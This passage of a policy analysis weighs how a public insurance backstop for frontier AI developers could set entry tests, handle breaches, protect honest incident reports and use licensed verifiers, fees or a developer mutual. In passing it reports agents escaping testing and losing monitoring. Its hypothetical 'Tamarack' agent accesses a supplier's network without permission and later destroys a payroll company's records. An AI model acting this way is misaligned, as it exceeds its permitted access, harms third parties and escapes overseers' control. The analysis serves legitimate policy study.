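As of early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly found a developer in breach of any of the three regimes. New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027. The European Commission has sent formal requests for information but appears to have announced no decision against any provider of a general-purpose model. An entry test based only on official findings would therefore have admitted every developer.

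### Waiting for a finding, or making one

A scheme could wait to withdraw cover until a court or regulator had found a breach. It would then need few investigators, and the developer would have had a fair hearing, but the finding could take years. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, won at trial in January 2020 and kept most of the award on appeal in April 2022. If the OpenAI case took as long, the scheme would renew the company's annual policy about six times before a final ruling. Many such cases also settle with no admission by the company, so a finding might never come.

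The scheme would also depend on which cases the attorney general chose to pursue. Attorneys general have limited staff and their own political concerns. A minor paperwork case might produce a quick finding while a complicated safety case produced none.

If the scheme made its own findings, it would become a regulator in most respects. It would have to demand documents, question staff, hear the developer's side, decide how much proof was enough and defend its decision in court. If its test referred directly to SB 53, it would also have to interpret California's law, perhaps differently from California's officials. Copying the duties into the insurance terms would avoid that conflict, because the scheme would be applying its own contract.

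Private insurers routinely decide whether customers have breached their policies without being considered regulators. A customer who disagrees can try another insurer, but no other insurer could replace a government's promise to pay for catastrophes. This difference matters most if cover is compulsory, as Trout proposed in 2024, because refusing cover would then amount to closing the company. A compulsory scheme would need the procedures of a licensing agency. A voluntary scheme could use simpler procedures, such as a quick provisional decision that raised the developer's share of losses, followed by a full hearing before any suspension.

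### Who pays when the scheme refuses

An insurer's most severe punishment for a breach is refusing to pay, but much of that punishment falls on the victims. Suppose a model causes $20 billion in damage. Private insurers and an industry pool pay the first $10.5 billion, and the government's layer covers the other $9.5 billion. The scheme's administrators then discover that the developer, which has $4 billion in assets available to pay claims, had ignored a required safeguard.

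| Response to the breach | Victims receive | Developer pays | Public pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to pay | $14.5 billion | $4 billion | Nothing |
| Pay victims, then recover from the developer | $20 billion | $4 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Make the developer bear the first $2 billion of the government's layer | $20 billion | $2 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Pay in full and suspend cover for future losses | $20 billion | Nothing for this loss | $9.5 billion |

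The developer loses the same $4 billion whether the government refuses to pay or pays and then recovers the money. Refusal shifts the remaining $5.5 billion loss from taxpayers to the victims without further punishing the developer. It may not save taxpayers that money either. If Trout and colleagues are right that a government couldn't credibly refuse to help after a disaster, Congress would probably compensate the victims anyway, and it would have given up its claim on the developer unless it had taken steps to preserve one.

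The best argument for refusing cover is that the threat would deter developers. It would deter only those with enough assets to pay for more of the damage than the other arrangements would require, because a company whose losses far exceed its assets would go bankrupt either way. Developers may also doubt that the government would carry out the threat.

Federal law has precedents for paying first and recovering later. Under a standard federal endorsement to trucking policies, the insurer must pay injured members of the public even if the trucking company breached its policy, and the company must then reimburse the insurer. Price-Anderson takes a related approach to the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites. In 1988 Congress let the department fine them for breaking safety rules, but they kept their public indemnity so that people harmed by an accident could still be paid.

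The scheme would recover little from a company with no money, so it could require financially weaker applicants to provide collateral or a guarantee from their owners before coverage begins. It should seek recovery only when a breach contributed to the loss or was serious and deliberate, so that a developer wouldn't owe $4 billion for filing an unrelated report two days late.

A higher retained loss (the share the developer bears itself) suits less serious breaches. The policy could set the amounts in advance, for example $50 million for a late incident report and $2 billion for releasing a model without a required safeguard. The developer would then know the price of each breach and have less to dispute with the government after an accident. The government should still pay victims first, in case the developer can't pay its share.

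Suspension is the weakest response to a disaster, but it could be very useful after a near miss. After a test escape like OpenAI's, the scheme might have refused to cover new models until the developer had repaired its testing environment. Suspending all cover would be riskier, because millions of people might still be using the older models and would lose their protection through no fault of their own. A sensible compromise, based on the SAFETY Act's rule for units already sold, would keep cover for models released before the suspension and deny it to later ones.

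In a voluntary scheme, a developer could still release the new model without insurance. Suspending its cover would then put pressure on the developer only if its investors, customers or private insurers cared about the missing cover.

### Whether the threat would discourage honest reports

A developer that could lose $100 million worth of cover by reporting an accident has a strong reason to keep quiet. Suppose the scheme cancels a year's cover after any serious incident, and an unreported incident has a 30 percent chance of coming out anyway. Reporting would cost the developer $100 million. Staying quiet would cost it $30 million on average, plus a California penalty of at most $1 million for the missed report, so reporting would leave it about $70 million worse off.

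The California lawsuit could reinforce this worry among other developers' lawyers. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint cites that number against the company, along with OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report the company published in November.

Yet secrecy carries legal risks too, because Bonta also accuses OpenAI of revealing too little. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's complaint that the company hadn't answered detailed questions, which left the full extent of the problem unknown. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their accidents publicly in July, even though they could already foresee lawsuits. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence of candor, because Hugging Face had disclosed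 the break-in first.

The usual reply is to protect people who report while still punishing concealment. American aviation has done this since the 1970s. Pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or pilots with a recent violation.

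A backstop could adopt a similar rule, under which a developer would keep its cover for an incident it reported promptly and lose it for one it hid. In the example, the developer would then lose no cover by reporting, but would still lose $30 million on average by staying silent. The protection should apply only to the report. The scheme should still be able to act if an auditor independently found that the developer had skipped a required safeguard. Otherwise, careless companies would admit to everything to protect themselves.

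SB 53 partly protects developers from having their incident reports used against them. An earlier version of the bill would have sent the reports to the attorney general, according to the California Legislature's record, but the final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which has no power to sue over them. However, nothing in SB 53 bars the attorney general from using a report, and New York's office must consider forwarding its reports to that state's attorney general. A promise of leniency from the backstop's own officials would bind neither attorney general, so a developer could keep its cover after an honest report and still find the report quoted in a lawsuit. Congress could bar that use in the backstop statute, but it would have to override state law and would take evidence away from the only officials who have yet taken a frontier developer to court over an escape from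 testing.

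## Using the rules as a minimum, and the alternatives

A scheme could add several conditions to the existing rules, including protection for honest incident reports. A government could instead add nothing, license private bodies to do the checking, or drop the safety test and rely on fees and shared losses to make developers careful.

| Design | What an applicant must do | What it costs to set up | Main weakness |
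|---|---|---|---|
| Any one regime is enough | Comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU rules | A few staff to check documents | The developer picks the easiest regime and largely sets its own level of care |
| Rules as a minimum | Comply with every regime that applies, and meet the scheme's own conditions | An office of specialists and a panel of outside assessors | Officials must judge which safeguards are good enough |
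| Licensed verification | Pass checks by a private body that a government has licensed | A licensing office, and technical standards that mostly don't exist yet | The developer usually chooses and pays the body |
| Incentives without a safety test | Pay a fee based on risk, or join an insurer that developers own | A regular survey of experts, or billions of dollars in capital | Fees may not reflect care, and developers may protect one another |

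### Accepting any one regime

A scheme that accepted compliance with any one of the three regimes could open within months and would give developers almost no new work. Its staff would confirm that the right documents exist, ask each developer's chief executive for a signed statement and watch for official findings of a breach.

The threat of losing cover would give developers a reason to obey the regime they chose. In California or New York, that mostly means keeping promises they wrote themselves, which rewards cautious drafting. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a LessWrong essay, makes this argument about the New York law.

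Letting developers choose which regime to qualify under makes the problem worse. If the EU tightened its code, a developer could apply under California's law the following year without changing its models. The scheme would always be about as strict as the mildest regime available to the applicant.

This design could still work as a temporary arrangement with a low limit. For example, the government might cover only the first $1 billion above the private layers for a year while it hired the people it needed for a better test.

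### Adding conditions to the rules

If the rules were only a minimum, a developer would have to comply with every regime that applied to it and also meet the terms of its policy. Those terms could fill the largest gaps in the borrowed rules:

- The safety framework must limit how often each safeguard may fail when experts attack it, and must forbid the release of a model whose risks the developer hasn't judged acceptable.
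- Outside assessors chosen by the scheme must test the safeguards before cover begins and every year afterward.
- The developer must estimate what its customers would lose in a week-long fault, and show how quickly it could withdraw a bad update.
- It must give the scheme 60 days' notice before it weakens its framework.
- Every applicant must meet these duties, whatever its revenue or computing power.

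Officials could base some of this on existing rules. The EU code contains a rule on release, and the Illinois audit law shows how to give an outsider access to unredacted documents. The hardest part would be choosing the failure limits, which officials could set separately for each kind of safeguard and revise at renewal.

The staff would cost little compared with the claims. Suppose the scheme employed 40 specialists at $400,000 each, or $16 million a year, and insured ten developers. If expected claims averaged $100 million a year per developer, as in the earlier example, they would total $1 billion. Reducing them by 1.6 percent would cover the cost of the staff. These figures are invented, and they leave out the developers' own costs, which could be much larger if an assessment delayed a profitable release.

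The design would fail if officials chose bad limits. A loose limit would give a weak safeguard the government's approval, which the developer might later cite in court. Developers could leave a voluntary scheme if the limits were too strict. For example, a developer that valued cover at $100 million a year would leave once the fees and extra safety work cost more than that, and the developers with the most safety work to do would probably leave first. Test results can also mislead. If the assessors used the same attacks every year, a developer could train its models to resist those attacks and little else.

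### One developer's year under both tests

Suppose a developer called Tamarack has $2 billion in annual revenue and applies for 2028 cover. Private insurers and an industry pool would pay the first $10.5 billion of any loss, and the government would pay the rest. In its framework, Tamarack promises that a person will approve every action its coding agent takes on another company's systems.

Tamarack applies in January. If compliance with SB 53 is enough, an official confirms that Tamarack's framework and transparency reports exist, and cover begins within two weeks. If SB 53 is only the minimum, assessors attack the safeguards before cover begins. They get the agent to skip the approval step in 4 percent of attempts, above the limit of 1 percent. Tamarack repairs the fault and its cover begins in March, so it goes two months without public insurance.

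By May, customers are complaining that approvals slow the agent down, so Tamarack wants to replace the human approver with an automated monitor. SB 53 allows this if Tamarack publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A scheme that relies on SB 53 can't object, and may not notice until renewal. Under the added conditions, Tamarack must give notice 60 days before the change. The assessors find that the monitor misses too many harmful actions, and the scheme refuses to cover an agent that works without human approval. Tamarack can keep the approval step or release the new version without public cover.

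In August, an agent that Tamarack is testing enters a supplier's network without permission and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, so SB 53 probably doesn't require a report, and the operators of a scheme that relies on it wouldn't find out. The added conditions require a report within 72 hours. Tamarack reports on time and keeps its existing cover, but the scheme won't cover new models until the company has repaired the test environment.

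In November, an agent doing routine work for a customer breaks into a payroll company and destroys its records. The insured losses come to $14 billion, and the government's share is $3.5 billion. If SB 53 was the only entry test, Tamarack has met it all year, so the government pays and has no breach on which to base a recovery.

Under the added conditions, the outcome depends on what Tamarack did in May:

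- If it kept the approval step, the attack might never have happened. If it happened anyway, the government would pay the same $3.5 billion, and Tamarack would owe nothing extra because it had kept to its policy.
- If it secretly removed the step, the government would pay the victims and then collect the $2 billion that the policy sets as the developer's share for such a breach. The public would bear $1.5 billion.
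- If it openly released the new version without public cover, the government would owe nothing under the policy. The victims would turn to Tamarack for the missing $3.5 billion, and then to Congress.

The stricter scheme is most useful in May and August, when it can still prevent the loss. It won't necessarily reduce the amount due in November.

### The objection that this is regulation by another name

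Borrowing the rules was supposed to spare the government from writing its own, but the added conditions would have the scheme set failure limits, choose assessors and refuse changes to a developer's framework, which is much of what a safety regulator does. Elected officials have already rejected some of these requirements. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill with annual audits, and New York removed its audit requirement and its limit on dangerous releases. If investors came to expect public cover, few developers could do without it, and the scheme's contracts would then impose requirements that those states chose not to put into law.

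But those officials were deciding what to demand of companies that hadn't asked the public for anything, while an applicant to the backstop wants the public to risk billions of dollars on its behalf. A government that covers the losses may reasonably ask for more than a transparency law does, just as a mortgage lender may require a survey that the law doesn't. Private insurers already do this. CSIS points out that building owners follow fire codes largely because they can't get fire insurance otherwise.

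This reply works well for a voluntary scheme. It is much weaker if Congress makes cover compulsory, because a developer could no longer refuse the bargain. Congress could also limit the scheme to conditions that plausibly reduce the chance or size of a claim, which would allow a rule about isolating test environments but exclude one about political bias in chatbots. Borrowing would still save a lot of work, since the scheme could use the states' definitions, the developers' existing documents and much of the reporting system.

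### Licensed verification

A government that doubts its own ability to judge safeguards could license independent verification organizations to do it. A staff member at Fathom, which developed this approach, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework." The article supports a federal version in which verifiers would test products directly and the government would decide how much risk is acceptable. This would address whether safeguards are adequate, a question the Illinois audits mostly leave to the developer.

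The laws and bills differ in how they persuade developers to take part.

| | Status | Who approves verifiers | Why a developer would take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted June 2026, starts July 2027 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | A pass counts as evidence in court |
| Ohio HB 628 | In committee in August 2026 | Attorney general | A pass creates a presumption against liability |
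| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026, criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence in court, but not conclusive |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office | The law would require checks every six months |

Connecticut will set the outcomes it wants, and the verifiers will write the technical criteria and check particular uses of AI against them. This arrangement suits a hospital better than a frontier developer. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) also requires a university institute to evaluate the program and make recommendations, which could give those running a backstop some of the first public evidence on whether licensed verification works.

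Ohio's bill would give developers the most protection. As CSIS describes it, a victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer engaged in intentional misconduct, made a material misrepresentation to the verifier, or concealed risks it discovered later. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough, so a verified developer that carelessly caused a $20 billion disaster might owe nothing. A backstop above its liability insurance would then pay the victims nothing. A scheme that used Ohio's verifiers would need to pay victims regardless of that presumption.

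The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analyzed an early version of SB 813 that gave developers civil immunity for harm from certified models. A later version included a commission that would publish both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither provision. CSIS's September paper still describes the immunity.

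SB 813 now requires the state agency to decide who is competent to assess AI risk, but not to set a level of safety that a model must reach. A backstop could choose assessors from California's list of approved verifiers and set its own pass mark. The law lets verifiers accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813. CIO Dive describes AB 1405 as a state registry for AI auditors with standards for their independence.

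The federal draft fits a backstop best. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), verifiers would check that large frontier developers obeyed the law and assess whether their frameworks and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of mitigation of catastrophic risks." They would report to CAISI's director, who could order extra checks. CSIS adds that a developer would have to hire its first verifier within a year of enactment and that CAISI would receive $100 million a year. An insurer could use one check at renewal and the other halfway through the policy.

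The draft would shield the verifiers themselves from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. That is a flaw for this purpose, because if a verifier carelessly passed a dangerous developer, the government might be unable to recover any of its loss from the verifier. The FRONTIER Act keeps licensed verifiers but would require them only for "very large" developers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office.

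### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid rating agencies to grade them, and a bank that disliked one agency's grade could go to another. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects the same thing to happen with AI verifiers. Because verifiers would depend on developers for repeat business, competition would push them toward leniency. A government could revoke the licenses of lenient verifiers, but it would need enough expertise to challenge their technical judgments. Weil points out that governments with that expertise would have much less reason to outsource the checking.

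CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, while verifiers would hold a public license. It adds that the Connecticut and Ohio texts forbid a verifier's staff from owning shares in or working for the companies they check. It also argues that an insurer relying on a verifier has a reason to notice bad work because its own money is still at stake.

The ban on owning shares is useful but doesn't address Weil's main worry, which is who pays the fee. CSIS also overstates the contrast. American securities regulators had officially recognized certain rating agencies since 1975, and that recognition made investors rely more on the agencies' grades. Licensing AI verifiers could have the same effect if the government then did little to oversee them.

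Having its own money at stake gives an insurer more reason to check a verifier's work on ordinary losses than on the losses a backstop covers. An insurer with a $500 million limit loses the same amount whether the damage is $600 million or $60 billion, so it gains nothing by checking whether a verifier looked for the larger disaster. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and make the insurers do the verifying, but he concedes that premiums won't reflect extreme risks that no insurer could pay for. For those risks, he wants insurers to disclose their assessments and face liability for false ones, and he wants targeted public oversight to continue.

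The government has the most to lose from the largest disasters, so it should choose the verifier and decide whether to rehire it, though the developer can still pay the verifier's fees.

### Private standards

A verifier needs a standard to check against, and private bodies have already written several. Trout and colleagues compare ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, with three other standards, including AIUC-1. ISO 42001 dates from 2023 and covers the management of all kinds of machine learning. It requires a company to test its systems for reliability but sets no minimum score. A developer could hold a valid certificate even if its safeguards against biological weapons were weak.

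AIUC-1 is much more specific. To prevent false answers, for instance, it prescribes filters that check an agent's output against its sources. Certification depends on third-party tests. Trout and colleagues compare this approach to measuring a car's braking distance, and a vaguer standard to checking only whether the car has brakes. The maintainers revise AIUC-1 every quarter, while ISO revisions probably take about five years.

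AIUC, which maintains the standard and sells insurance tied to it, would profit if a public scheme adopted it. Three of the comparison's authors work there, and they say the others take no position on the standard's relative merits.

AIUC-1 would be a poor entry test for frontier developers even without that conflict. It deals with businesses that build and use AI agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. It could be useful in the private policies beneath a backstop, where an insurer may want to know, for example, how a hospital supervises its agents. As with a borrowed law, a public official should approve each quarterly revision of AIUC-1 before it changes the terms of public cover.

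### Fees from a survey of experts

Under Trout's 2024 proposal for compulsory government indemnities, a developer would pay a separate fee for each training run above a computing threshold. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts would estimate the probability of each in a regular survey.

If the experts put the chance of a $50 billion disaster from one training run at 0.1 percent, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $50 million. A developer that could convince them it had halved the risk would save $25 million, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on safety. It would pay the fee before anything went wrong, which matters because a bankrupt company can't pay for a disaster afterward.

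Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, each expert gives an opinion and predicts what the others will say. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 40 percent of experts say the risk is above 0.1 percent, but the group expected only 20 percent to say so. The score depends on the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, so "above" scores ln(40/20), or about 0.69, and "below" scores ln(60/80), or about −0.29. Experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to be honest too.

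The developers taking part in the survey would want a low fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, making sure that most respondents are independent, fining collusion and rewarding people who expose it. But the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, and no one can check those answers against actual disasters. If all the experts shared the same blind spot, they could honestly agree on the wrong number. The fee would also vary widely with the estimate, from $5 million at 0.01 percent to $500 million at 1 percent.

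A more basic problem is that the fee may not reward care. Trout criticizes the old federal fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator couldn't reduce them by running the plant more safely. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and his sample survey question covers any model trained with a given amount. Two developers with equally large models would then pay the same fee even if one was reckless. To reward care, the survey would have to ask experts about named developers, and the experts would need reliable information about each one's safeguards. That information would have to come from the same kinds of documents and tests that an entry test uses.

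Trout would return some of the revenue to developers through grants for safety research. Under a formula called quadratic financing, the government adds up the square roots of the private contributions to a project and squares the sum to set the project's total funding. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favors research that several companies find useful, but companies could exploit it by agreeing to contribute to one another's projects.

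Under Reti and Weil's proposed catastrophe bonds, investors would charge for risk. A developer would pay a surcharge that rose or fell with an independent index of its safety practices. If a good score cut its payments from 14 percent of the cover to 10 percent, the ends of their estimated range, a developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year. That is a small reward if the safer choice means delaying a major product. The index would also need public disclosures and outside audits, so these bonds wouldn't remove the need to check safety either.

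### A mutual insurer owned by developers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout relies on developers to monitor one another. He would require a few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, including attacks with weapons of mass destruction and critical infrastructure failures. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects some might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at annual premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but the market would probably fail much past $500 million.

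The developers could fill the gap by forming a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members. If they didn't, the government would threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly, at higher premiums. Trout would forbid a developer to meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. Otherwise the richest developers would insure themselves and face no outside scrutiny.

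Suppose five developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, so that each paid $400 million. The developer that caused the accident would pass $1.6 billion of the cost to its competitors, which would weaken its reason to be careful. But each competitor would have $400 million at stake in that developer's safety. Together they could inspect it, raise its premium or threaten to expel it. They might also pay for safety research that no company would fund alone. Trout notes that most of the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, and nuclear operators have their own mutual.

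Rivals may be poor inspectors, though. A developer won't want a competitor's engineers examining its unreleased models, so the mutual would need independent staff. Five companies that meet regularly could also agree to inspect one another leniently. Their stake is limited too, because they would pay nothing toward losses above $2 billion unless Congress added an industry pool that collected from them after a disaster, as the nuclear scheme does.

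Trout notes that courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could therefore reduce its claims by keeping the common standard low, and would have less interest in research that raised it. He prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

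A mutual also does little if its members rarely owe damages. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's expert group in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance "likely will not work without liability." In the earlier example of a biological attack, if a court held only the attackers liable, the mutual would have no claim to pay. Congress would have to decide when developers are liable for catastrophes before it could rely on their insurer to keep them careful.
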